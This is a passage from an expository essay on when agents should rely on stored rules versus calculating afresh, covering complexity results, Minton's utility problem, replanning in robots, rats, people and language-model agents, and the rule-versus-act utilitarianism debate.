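3. Seeing whether the questioner was convinced would then solve the original problem. So if some PSPACE problem has no small circuits, some of these worlds have no small good policies.

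The argument works even with a fairly bad policy. If a policy earned only a tenth of the best possible reward, the computer could run the interrogation ten times. The policy would convince the questioner at least once with probability at least 65% when the answer is yes, but it would almost never do so when the answer is no. The theorem therefore rules out small policies that earn any fixed polynomial fraction of the best reward, for infinitely many sizes of world.

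The theorem assumes that some PSPACE problem has no circuits of polynomial size. This is a safer assumption than the one behind Jonsson and Backstrom's result, because it holds if even one NP problem has no such circuits. Liberatore's *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse.

In worlds like these, an agent that discarded its description of the world and kept only rules would need much more memory or make much worse choices. The description stores the knowledge compactly, although using it takes a lot of computation. An agent therefore has good reason to keep some facts even when it acts mostly on rules.

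Storing the values of situations may not save memory either. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes worlds that small circuits can represent but whose action values need exponentially large circuits. But the paper only considers circuits with a fixed number of layers, however many inputs there are. With "and", "or" and "not" gates, such circuits need exponential size even to tell whether an odd number of sensors are on, which a small, deeper circuit can do. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also questions whether the difference is significant.

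The complexity results of 2026 do not weaken Karp and Lipton's theorem or that of Allender and colleagues. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis still take far more than polynomial time, so they do not provide small circuits for 3-SAT or collapse the hierarchy. The proof that VP ≠ VNP is consistent with both theorems' assumptions but does not prove them. Faster algorithms can even help prove that some functions need large circuits, as Ryan Williams showed in the early 2010s. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) uses the new algorithms this way, but proving the theorems' assumptions would require much stronger results.

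### When more rules make an agent slower

A store of rules can fit in memory and still take too long to use, because the agent has to find out which rules apply. In 1988 Steven Minton called this the utility problem. For a rule that the agent checks at every decision, he defined

utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking it.

Suppose a rule takes 5 milliseconds to check, applies to 2% of decisions, and saves 200 milliseconds when it applies. It saves an average of 4 milliseconds per decision, which is 1 millisecond less than it takes to check. A thousand rules like this would make the average decision a second slower, even though each rule is correct and saves time whenever it applies.

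Minton tested PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules for guiding its search by analyzing its own successes and failures. He gave it 100 problems in each of three areas: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling work in a machine shop. PRODIGY estimated how much search each new rule would save, measured how long the rule took to check, and discarded any rule that took more time to check than it saved. It solved the problems faster with the remaining rules than without learning, but became slower when Minton switched off the selection. The experiments therefore support learning rules, provided the agent also discards those that slow it down.

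Even a single rule can take too long to check. In 1990 Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described "expensive chunks", rules learned by the Soar system that took extremely long to check. Suppose a rule applies if a road leads from X to Y, another from Y to Z, and so on for ten roads. If three roads leave every junction, the program may have to try 3^10 = 59,049 routes to see whether the rule applies. Tambe and colleagues solved this by restricting how Soar programs describe situations, so that each condition can match at most one thing. Checking ten conditions then takes about ten steps. But these rules are less general, so a program may need many more of them.

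Large numbers of rules turned out to be easier to handle than Minton's formula suggests. In 1993 Robert Doorenbos reported on a program that had learned 113,000 rules. The standard methods for matching rules slowed down as the number of rules grew, partly because each change in the situation affected more of them. Doorenbos changed one of these methods to skip work on rules that could not currently apply, and two of his programs then learned more than 100,000 rules without slowing down significantly. Minton's formula counts every check against a rule, so a rule that the agent rarely has to check can be worth keeping even if it seldom applies.

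### Do rules replace knowledge of the world?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent doesn't need an internal model, because the world is its own best model. Pengi, the program that plays a game without stored facts, seems to support him. On Meaningness, Chapman adds that neural networks have also learned to play games, and that if they contain any factual knowledge, nobody can find it.

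Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that such knowledge can be found in any agent that is competent at a wide enough range of goals. In their theorem, the agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can involve up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between two such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer who sees only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

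√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 30% of the time. The observer asks the robot either to press a green button and then have the door open on at most k of 100 pushes, or to press a red button and then have it open on more than k. The robot's first press shows which result it bets on. As k rises, a competent robot switches from red to green at around 30, so the observer can estimate the probability from the switch. If δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error in the estimate is at most 0.07. With goals a hundred times as long, it is at most 0.007.

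Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on trained agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, which was lower for agents that could handle longer goals.

An agent whose rules must serve many goals over many steps therefore has to learn how its world works, even if its designer gives it only rules. The theorem does not require the agent to store this knowledge as facts or to plan with it, since a large enough table of actions for every goal would satisfy the theorem. The agent can therefore store procedures instead of declarative knowledge, but the procedures must contain much of the same information.

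Pengi plays one game with a fixed aim, so it is not a counterexample. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a model. It can know that one lever is more likely to work than another even if no one could infer either probability from its choices. Even a general agent may know little about rare events. If the door jams on one push in a thousand, the bound for n = 101 and δ = 0.1 allows an error of nearly 0.005, almost five times the true probability.

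The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole situation, that the world has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions and extends the result to less general agents.

It also leaves out computation, which matters more here. The observer has to offer a separate series of bets for every combination of state, action and next state. The artificial world has 2,000 such combinations, but a robot that keeps track of 100 yes-or-no facts has far too many states for the observer to do this. The robot's policy may determine all the probabilities and still be useless to anyone who needs one quickly, just as a telephone directory sorted by name is little help in finding who has a given number, even though it contains the answer.

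## When should an agent set aside a stored rule and calculate afresh?

A stored rule can be right when an agent works it out and wrong by the time the agent uses it, because the world may have changed in between. An agent that recalculated every time would avoid this problem, but it would then save nothing by having the rule. It should recalculate when

p × G > c,

where p is the probability that the rule is out of date, G is the average gain from correcting an out-of-date rule, and c is the cost of calculating. This is the value of computation, applied to a rule the agent already has.

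Suppose a driver has a stored route to a customer and needs 2 minutes to work out a new one. If there are roadworks on the old route, a new route saves 30 minutes on average. The driver should recalculate if the probability of roadworks is above 2/30, or about 6.7%. If long-lasting roadworks have a 1% chance of starting each day, the driver can rely on a new route for six days and should recalculate on the seventh. If a radio report raises the probability to 20%, recalculating saves 6 minutes on average and takes 2, so the driver should recalculate at once.

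Without such reports, an agent has to decide how often to recalculate. Suppose it is carrying out a long plan that goes out of date with probability q at each step, and every step on an out-of-date plan wastes an amount L. If the agent recalculates every k steps, its average loss per step is about

c/k + qLk/2,

as long as changes are rare. The loss is smallest when k = √(2c/(qL)). If calculating takes 2 minutes, a wasted step loses 1 minute and q is 1%, the agent should recalculate about every 20 steps. If the world changes four times as fast, it should do so every 10 steps, and if calculating takes four times as long, every 40. The exact interval matters little. Recalculating every 10 or 40 steps instead of 20 raises the loss from about 0.2 to 0.25 minutes per step, whereas recalculating at every step raises it to 2.

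### Plans as filters

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue that plans not only tell an agent what to do but also reduce how much it has to think. Someone who has decided to go to a meeting doesn't have to keep comparing everything else she could do at that time. She only has to work out how to get there, and she can ignore any option that would make her miss it. The plan can leave details open. For example, she may decide to buy a book on the way and choose later how to pay for it.

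Bratman and colleagues propose an agent with a "compatibility filter" that discards new options that conflict with its existing plans. A second mechanism, the "filter override", lists conditions under which the agent should reconsider a plan and compare it with the conflicting option. Filtering has to take much less computation than deliberating, so the filter may rely on a crude test, such as whether two activities overlap in time. It will then sometimes block options that the agent could have combined with its plans.

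"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" gives the example of Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a blank screen by replacing its display tube, and takes a new tube along.

| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Was that the better choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Yes, and turns it up | Yes |
| Repairing the old tube would be slightly better than replacing it | Yes, and repairs it | No, deciding took longer than it was worth |
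| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Yes, and replaces it anyway | No |
| A spare tube that is worse than the one Rosie brought | No | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, which is easy to compare | No | No |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing them would delay important jobs | No | Yes |

No design can prevent an agent from ever reconsidering needlessly or missing a worthwhile change. To reconsider exactly when it would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent would have to know the result already, and then it could adopt the new option without deliberating. A designer can only reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Rosie should usually reconsider before replacing a tube if tubes are expensive, even though this sometimes wastes time, but should usually keep to the plan if the choice is between two nearly identical tubes.

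Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might adjust its own override conditions, making them stricter after too much fruitless deliberation and looser after too many missed opportunities. The second adjustment is harder because an agent often can't find out what it missed unless it reconsiders, so it would have to reconsider now and then just to check.

### Bold and cautious agents

In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested agents with different degrees of commitment to their plans in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear at random. An agent scores points by reaching a hole before it disappears. "Bold" agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while "cautious" ones reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured each agent's score as a share of the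 points available.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly and planning was fast, cautious agents did better, because they soon gave up on holes that had vanished and turned to new ones. Slower planning favored bold agents. Bold agents also improved if they reconsidered when their target vanished or a nearer hole appeared. Both events are easy to detect, so they make good conditions for overriding a stored rule.

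If the world changes fast enough, frequent replanning fails too. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) compares how long a program takes to find a path among moving obstacles with how long that path stays usable. On three maps, planning took longer than the plan stayed valid in 0.6%, 10.8% and 11.1% of cases. In these cases, an agent that replanned whenever its plan expired could stay at its starting point forever. The paper's solution is to replace replanning with a better stored rule, a plan computed in advance for every possible starting time, which leaves the agent almost nothing to calculate when it sets off.

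### Habits in rats

Psychologists study a similar choice in animals, between habitual and goal-directed control. Many of them describe the two with ideas from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards. Habitual, or model-free, control stores a value Q for each action in each situation, which estimates how much reward the action brings. If the reward r comes immediately, the agent updates the value after each attempt by

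Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Choosing an action then only requires looking up the stored values. Goal-directed, or model-based, control stores what each action leads to and how good each result is, and works out the values of the actions when it needs them.

Model-free and model-based agents respond differently when a reward changes. Suppose pressing a lever has a stored value of 1, the food it delivers becomes unpleasant (worth −1), and the learning rate α is 0.1. A model-free agent has to press the lever and eat the food seven times before the stored value falls below zero. A model-based agent that learns elsewhere that the food is unpleasant can stop pressing at once.

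Christopher Adams tested this with rats in 1982. The rats learned to press a lever for food. Some of them then ate the same food away from the lever and received an injection that made them ill, so they came to dislike it. Adams then gave the rats the lever again but delivered no food, so they could not learn from pressing that its result was now bad. To press less, they had to combine what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food. Rats that had come to dislike the food pressed much less than the others after 100 rewarded presses in training, but about as much as the others after 500.

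Later experiments linked the two kinds of control to different parts of the brain. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stayed sensitive to the food's value however long they trained. After damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, even moderately trained rats kept pressing for food they no longer valued.

### Which kind of control should decide?

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain uses whichever system, habit or planning, has the less uncertain value estimates. The habitual system's estimates are uncertain at first because they are based on little experience, and become more certain with practice. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but its estimates remain somewhat uncertain because an agent can rarely follow every consequence to the end. Habit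 should therefore take over after enough training, as it did in the rats.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, object that in this model both systems always finish their calculations before the agent picks one, so relying on habit would save no time. But animals become faster with practice. At a fork in a maze, rats at first stop and look from side to side, as if considering each path, and they do this much less after long training.

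Keramati and colleagues propose that an agent should plan only if the expected gain from knowing an action's true value is greater than the reward it would lose while planning. If the agent earns R per second on average and planning takes τ seconds, the condition is

value of perfect information > R × τ.

The agent estimates the expected gain from planning from its habits alone, by storing how uncertain each value is. Suppose this gain is 0.5 and planning takes 3 seconds. An agent that earns 0.1 per second should plan, since it forgoes only 0.3 in that time. An agent that earns 0.2 per second would forgo 0.6, so it should rely on habit.

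In simulations, an agent that had practiced for 40 trials when the food lost its value changed its behavior immediately. An agent that practiced for longer stopped planning after almost 100 trials, and it kept pressing the lever when the food lost its value after 240 trials. The model also explains an exception found in real rats. When rats can choose between two levers that deliver different but equally good foods, they remain sensitive to the value of each food even after long training. The two values are so close that a small error in estimating either could change which lever seems better, so planning remains worthwhile.

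The model also shows how a sensible rule for when to recalculate can fail. After 240 trials, the agent's stored values are precise, so it estimates that planning would gain almost nothing. But it learned those values when the food was still good. The simulated agent starts planning again only after many unrewarded presses have lowered its average reward and brought the stored values of its actions closer together. An agent that judges a rule only by its past results with that rule will notice a change too late. It also needs to respond to other evidence, such as having been ill after eating the food.

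Keramati and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in assuming that planning always gives the right values. In an unfamiliar task, an agent may have good reason to doubt its habits but know too little to plan any better.

### How much does planning earn?

Experiments with people often use the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. In a version with a space theme, a participant chooses one of two spaceships. One flies to a red planet 70% of the time and a purple planet 30% of the time, and the other does the reverse. On each planet, the participant chooses between two aliens. Each alien's probability of giving a reward drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

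Suppose the ship that usually goes to the red planet happens to fly to the purple one, and an alien there gives a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose the same ship again, because that choice led to a reward. A planner becomes more likely to choose the other ship, which is more likely to reach the purple planet. People's choices usually mix the two, and researchers describe the mixture by a weight from 0 (pure habit) to 1 (pure planning).

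Many researchers assumed that planning in this task takes more effort but earns more. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated it with a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness in choice, and found that planning earned almost nothing extra. They gave five reasons:

- The aliens' reward probabilities are too similar for the choice to matter much.
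- The probabilities change so slowly that habits can keep up.
- The ships often fly to the wrong planet.
- Each planet offers a choice of two aliens, so both planets often have a fairly good one.
- A single win or loss says little about an alien's probability of giving a reward.

Kool and colleagues designed a new task that changed all five features. In simulations, each change to the original task had little effect alone on the relationship between planning and reward, but together they made it about 230 times as strong. They had 406 people do one task or the other. In the original task, the estimated reward per trial was 0.52 points for someone who relied entirely on habit, and only 0.002 more for someone who always planned. In the new task, the estimates were 0.58 and 1.25 points, so planning more than doubled the reward.

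Earlier experiments found that people rely more on habit in the two-step task when they are stressed, doing something else at the same time, or very practiced. If planning gains nothing in this task, then G in the rule for recalculating is close to zero, and saving the effort is sensible. Relying on habit here is therefore not evidence that someone lacks self-control or decides badly, although the task can still measure how much a person plans.

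It is less clear whether people rely on habit because they have noticed that planning isn't worth the effort. They planned more in the new task than in the original, with a median weight on planning of 0.48 compared with 0.27. This fits the idea that people weigh the benefit of planning against the effort. But as Kool and colleagues point out, the new task also differed in that each ship always reached the same planet and participants could lose points. Either difference alone might have prompted more planning.

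### Habits made of plans

People can also store part of a plan and calculate the rest. In 2015 Quentin Huys and colleagues asked people to plan several moves through a small maze in which every move gained or lost money. People divided long problems into shorter ones in a way that saved nearly as much computation as possible. They also came to reuse particular sequences of moves, which varied from person to person. They tended to stop considering a path once it included a large loss, so they sometimes missed paths whose later gains would have made up for it.

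If people store sequences of actions, some behavior that looks model-free may have a different cause. Someone who chooses a spaceship and an alien as a single unit may repeat both after a reward, without updating a separate value for the ship. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports evidence that people use both stored sequences and model-free learning. *Hierarchical Action Control* questions the common view that habits and goal-directed actions compete, and describes how they can work together. For example, a driver might deliberately choose to go to the office and then make the familiar turns without deciding on each one. The driver may recalculate before starting a sequence but miss a change partway through it.

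A habitual response may also be ready before someone has finished deciding what to do. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment in which people learned to press one of four keys for each of four pictures. One group practiced for 4,000 trials over four days, and another for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures. When people had to respond quickly, the group with more practice pressed the old keys more often. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ. This suggests that long practice leaves a habitual response ready even when someone knows it is wrong, and that a little extra time is enough to replace it.

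But time pressure doesn't make habits uncontrollable. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* used a 600-millisecond limit and found that at least half the participants adjusted how much a habit influenced them depending on whether it matched their current goal.

### How often should a language-model agent replan?

Many programs that use a language model as an agent have it reason before every action. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested whether such agents do better when they reason less often. Their main test was Crafter, a simple survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They varied how often Llama 3.3 70B planned, and trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to choose when to plan.

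| Agent | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 70B model, never plans | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B model, plans every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B model, plans at every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Trained 8B model, never plans | 0.298 | 878 |
| Trained 8B model, chooses when to plan | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The 70B model scored lower when it planned at every step than when it planned every four steps. The cautious agents in Tileworld lost points because thinking took time, but that can't explain this result, since the game waited while the model was thinking. Paglieri and colleagues also had agents search for a target in a partly hidden network. Those that planned at every step went back and forth the most, probably because they kept changing their plans, which may also explain the lower score in the game.

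The rule for recalculating assumes that a new calculation is at least as good as the stored one, which may be false when calculations are unreliable. If an agent's current plan has a 90% chance of being good and a new one would have only an 80% chance, the agent should keep the current plan even if replanning takes no effort.

The best planning frequency also varied between models. Before training, the 8B model did worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in the network task when it planned often than when it planned once at the start or not at all, perhaps because the task was easy for it. All these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the exact frequencies may not apply to newer models.

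When told to plan only when necessary, the models often planned either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues first trained the 8B model on 1,024 games in which a larger model had planned at various intervals, and then trained it further with rewards. With rewards alone, the model that could choose when to plan scored 0.210, worse than the 0.274 of one that never planned. In another experiment, they subtracted points for every token of planning. The agents then planned less but scored about the same, possibly because training had turned some of their planning into habit.

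More recent work looks for better signals of when to replan. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent replans when its partner's behavior contradicts its expectations. It usually replanned only a few times per episode, while other triggers, such as replanning every ten steps, typically led to tens of replans or even more than a hundred for a similar reward. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) addresses how replanning slows down during a task as the record of past events grows. Its controller decides both whether to replan and how many tokens to allow. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) still treats how long an agent should act before replanning as an open question.

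An agent whose plan fails can also repair it instead of starting again. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) compares these options mathematically, including a penalty for surprising people or other agents who rely on the old plan. Suppose a repaired travel plan is worth 3 less than the best new one, takes 1 unit of effort and changes one booking, while a new plan takes 2 units and changes seven bookings. Repairing loses 4 plus the penalty for one change, and replanning loses 2 plus the penalty for seven, so repairing is better if the penalty per change is more than 1/3.

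In Tewari's model, repairing a plan is best when the damage is shallow, and replanning or giving up is worthwhile only when the damage is deep enough. The damage depends on how the plan's steps are connected. If ten steps must follow one another and a random one fails, the agent has to recheck 5.5 steps on average, including the failed one. If the ten steps instead form two independent chains of five, the average is 3.

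Tewari also concludes that if replanning were free, the only reason to keep an old plan would be that others rely on it. But Tewari assumes that a new plan is always the best one available. The agents that planned at every step in Crafter did not always find the best plan, so they would have had good reason to keep their old plans even when playing alone.

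## Is it rational to follow a rule when an exception seems better?

An agent may calculate that breaking a rule would be better this time, even though the rule is still sound. For example, someone who keeps promises may work out that breaking one today would do more good. If the calculation is right, keeping the promise looks like a mistake. But the person adopted the rule partly to avoid relying on such calculations.

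Moral philosophers have argued about cases like this mainly in debates about utilitarianism, the view that what is right depends on the consequences for everyone. Act utilitarians judge each act by its own consequences and treat "keep your promises" as a rule of thumb. Rule utilitarians judge an act by whether it follows a good rule, and judge the rule by the consequences of adopting it. The same question arises for any agent that wants to maximize expected utility, whatever it values.

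### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

Critics have often objected that nobody could live by act utilitarianism. Someone who sees a man drowning and stops to compare the consequences of helping and not helping has in effect chosen not to help. The options are also endless, since the person could always take one step to the left or two steps back.

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that this objection confuses a criterion of right action with a procedure for deciding. A criterion states what makes an act right, while a procedure is a method for choosing what to do. A true criterion can be useless as a procedure. For example, "An act is right if it has the property of rightness" is true but doesn't help anyone choose. Likewise, good consequences might be what makes acts right even if people who try to calculate them usually act worse.

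Bales also discusses Richard Brandt's example of a Frenchman in wartime England. The government has asked people to heat their rooms to no more than 50°F. The Frenchman expects nearly everyone to comply, so he reasons that using a little extra gas won't affect the war and will make him more comfortable. If everybody reasoned like this, the country might lose the war. Bales accepts that this would be a disaster and that it is an objection to reasoning this way, but argues that it does not settle what makes an act right.

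In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill compared moral rules to the Nautical Almanac, a book of tables giving the positions of the sun, moon and stars. Navigation depends on astronomy, but sailors have no time to do the calculations on board, so they take an almanac calculated in advance. Mill thought that people should also start life with their minds made up on common questions of right and wrong.

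In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that people should always keep a rule that is generally useful and generally observed, even though breaking it would sometimes be better. He reasoned that they can never know which cases are exceptions, and that in any given case the rule is more likely to be right than their judgment that the case is an exception. He added that people who want to break a rule are usually biased, and that even a justified breach may encourage others to commit unjustified ones. Where a rule is not generally observed, he thought people should consider the consequences directly.

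### Does expected utility make the theory usable?

Nobody can know for certain which act will turn out best, so many utilitarians have tried using expected utility instead of actual utility. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, illustrates the idea with a case from Frank Jackson. Dr. Jill has three drugs for a patient. Drug B will cure him with some side effects (worth 75). Of drugs A and C, one will cure him completely (worth 100) and the other will kill him (worth −100). Prescribing the complete cure would have the best actual result, but she has no way of finding out which drug it is. The expected utilities are 0 for A, 0 for C and 75 for B, so she should prescribe B.

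Feldman objects that this works only because the example is simple. A real doctor who followed the principle step by step would have to list every alternative and every possible outcome of each, assign each outcome a value and a probability, and then do the sums. Feldman found at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States, which makes about 288 million pairs of drugs, even before the doctor considers different doses. Feldman takes an outcome to be a complete way the world might go. In one such outcome, a patient feels so much better that he and his wife conceive a child, who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Dr. Jill has no idea what number to give that outcome, and her patient would die long before she finished the list. Feldman concludes that expected utility is at least as hard to work out as actual utility.

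Dr. Jill could ignore most of this and consider only a few suitable drugs and their main effects, which amounts to using one of Savage's small worlds. Feldman asks how she would know what to leave out. Presumably she would know from her medical training, but then she is relying on stored knowledge rather than planning from first principles.

Others reply that rough estimates are good enough. J. J. C. Smart pointed out in 1973 that people often make rough judgments of probability in their own affairs, and said that they may sometimes have to toss a penny. Feldman answers that if guessing is acceptable, people can just as well guess which act has the best actual consequences. But a rough estimate of expected utility is more useful to Dr. Jill than a guess about the actual best act. If she guesses which drug will actually turn out best, she will choose A or C and have an even chance of killing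 her patient, whereas even a very crude estimate of expected utility will lead her to choose B.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested that people might be good at sensing which option has the highest expected utility without calculating it. Feldman takes this to mean that they would look at a long list of numbers and see the answer, which he thinks only a mathematical savant could do. But a skilled person's intuition need not involve a list of numbers. The chess network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations, for example, picks strong moves without searching. The quality of such intuition is limited by the experience behind it, and nobody has experience of most of an act's distant consequences.

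The most direct reply is that a criterion need not be usable as a guide. Feldman accepts this and thinks Bales answered the original complaint long ago, but he disputes the claim that expected utility makes the theory practical. Someone who accepts the reply still has to decide what to do. Feldman suggests asking an expert, following conventional morality, or tossing a coin if little is at stake. He would calculate only in unusual cases, such as a medical choice between a few treatments with known success rates. People can still use the criterion to compare such methods by their results, much as bounded optimality compares programs, if they can observe enough of the results.

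### The charge of rule worship

In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) thought that Mill's comparison of moral rules with the almanac was misleading, because the real almanac always gives the same answer as a full calculation, whereas moral rules have exceptions. Smart imagines instead that the planets occasionally behave irregularly, so the almanac is right only 99% of the time, but a long calculation from the original data is always right. A sailor without time for the calculation should use the almanac. But a sailor who has done the calculation, and is sure of it, would be foolish to follow the almanac when the two disagree.

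Smart argues that moral rules are no different. If keeping a rule has the best results 99% of the time, it is an excellent rule of thumb. But if someone knows that breaking it would prevent misery in this case, keeping it is "superstitious rule-worship". Smart says the general usefulness of a class of acts is no reason to do one of them, just as nobody should play cricket for Australia because all his brothers have. The comparison is fair within limits. His brothers' selection is some evidence of a player's ability, but it stops mattering once the selectors have watched him play.

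Smart advises caution about breaking rules. He expects that someone who considers all the effects of breaking a promise, including weaker trust in promises, will rarely decide to break one. He then tests his view on a case where most of these effects are absent. On a desert island, a man promises a dying friend that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he realizes that a hospital would do more good with the money, and nobody else knows about the promise. Smart thinks it would be most rational to give the money to the hospital, though he admits that he would probably keep the promise himself.

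A good habit can therefore produce an act that is wrong by the act utilitarian's criterion. In another of Smart's examples, someone dives into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and rescues a drowning man, who turns out to be Hitler. Smart says the rescue was wrong but a utilitarian should still praise the rescuer, because people who rescue others without stopping to calculate usually do good.

### How often is an apparent exception real?

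The best defense of keeping the rule is that people make mistakes when they calculate. Smart accepts this defense in his example of sailors who use an almanac. Suppose the almanac is wrong 1% of the time and the navigator miscalculates 5% of the time. When the two disagree, the almanac is right more than four times in five, so the navigator should normally trust it.

Suppose that 5% of the cases a rule covers are true exceptions, where breaking it would be better. The agent's calculation flags 80% of these as exceptions, but also flags 10% of the ordinary cases. In 1,000 cases, it flags 40 of the 50 true exceptions and 95 of the 950 ordinary cases. So only 40 of the 135 flagged cases, or about 30%, are true exceptions. Moral calculations are probably less reliable than the one in this example.

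If a justified departure from the rule gains G and an unjustified one loses L, departing in every flagged case pays only if

40 × G > 95 × L,

which means that G must be more than about 2.4 times L. If only 1% of cases are true exceptions, G must be more than 12 times L.

These numbers support Moore's claim that an apparent exception is probably not a real one, but not his conclusion that people should never break the rule, because he overlooked how much is at stake. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch might come across a stranger who seems to need a hospital urgently. Breaking the promise could do hundreds of times more good than harm, so they should break it even if the stranger probably isn't ill.

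The defense therefore fails once the agent has allowed for its own mistakes. If G is five times L, departing is better on average even though most departures are unjustified. Smart makes this point by asking what reason remains to keep a rule after someone has accounted for their own fallibility and bias. The possibility of error cannot be that reason, because they have already included it.

The argument for following the rule also fails if the agent can easily check its work. Suppose it repeats the calculation and departs from the rule only if both results favor an exception. If the mistakes are independent, this happens in an average of 32 true exceptions and 9.5 ordinary cases, so about 77% of the departures are justified. Checking helps much less if the mistakes come from bias. Smart's example is an unhappily married man considering divorce. He will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness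 and underestimate the harm to his children, and he will do the same when he thinks it over again. People may also be wrong when they are confident that they have allowed for their bias. If the calculation actually flags 20% of ordinary cases instead of 10%, G has to be 4.75 times L for departures to break even.

### Hare's two levels

R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) combines rules with calculation. At what Hare called the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple, thoroughly learned principles, such as telling the truth. At the critical level, they consider consequences in detail, both to choose these principles and to decide what to do when two of them conflict. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no bias, who would need only critical thinking, and a "prole" who could not think critically at all. Real people are somewhere in between. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston,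 2014) uses the name "indirect utilitarianism" for views like Hare's, which separate the criterion from the decision procedure.

It is difficult to know when to switch between the intuitive and critical levels. Hare thought that philosophy has no general answer, because it depends on how much ability and strength of character people believe they have at the time. But people who are tired, frightened or tempted are likely to misjudge both. And if they have to think critically about every case to decide whether it needs critical thinking, the intuitive level saves them no effort.

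An agent can partly solve this problem by deciding in advance which signs will justify reconsidering a rule, as Bratman and colleagues proposed for plans. Suppose an easily recognized sign, such as a threat to someone's life, appears in 60% of true exceptions and 5% of ordinary cases. The agent calculates only when it sees the sign, and its calculations are as reliable as before. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases, with a loss of 1 for each unjustified departure from the rule.

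| When the agent departs from the rule | Justified departures | Unjustified departures | Total if each justified departure gains 1 | Total if each gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whenever its calculation favors it | 40 | 95 | −55 | 305 |
| Only if the sign is also present | 24 | About 5 | 19 | 235 |

Waiting for the sign prevents most mistakes but misses more than half of the true exceptions. It is the best of these policies when a true exception gains about as much as a mistake loses, even without counting the time it saves. When a true exception gains ten times what a mistake loses, the agent does better to calculate every time.

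Bernard Williams doubted that the two levels can stay separate in one mind. Someone who sees honesty as only a useful device may find it hard to be wholeheartedly honest when a lie looks more useful. The levels could instead belong to different people. Henry Sidgwick thought it quite likely that utilitarians should not spread their doctrine too widely, since most people might do more good by not calculating. Smart respects this view but disagrees, partly because he thought that governments in the age of the hydrogen bomb needed to think more about consequences and less about their supposed rights.

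### Deciding how to decide

A firm rule is only one way to avoid a full calculation. In 1999 Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Cass Sunstein introduced the term "second-order decision" for choosing a strategy that simplifies later choices. In *Second-Order Decisions* (2023), Sunstein sorts these strategies by when they require effort.

| | Little effort at the moment of choice | Much effort at the moment of choice |
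|---|---|---|
| **Little effort beforehand** | Picking, small steps | Delegation |
| **Much effort beforehand** | Rules, presumptions, routines | Deliberating at length both times |

A rule settles nearly every case in advance, whereas a presumption holds unless there is a special reason against it. Both are useful when an agent faces many similar decisions. Rules are better when others need to know what to expect. An army with constantly changing recruits, for instance, may accept some bad results from a rule so that everyone does the same thing. Presumptions allow exceptions, but someone has to judge them. In the table of departures, a firm rule is better than a presumption that is dropped after any unfavorable calculation, if gains and losses are equal. It is worse than a presumption that is dropped only when the sign is also present.

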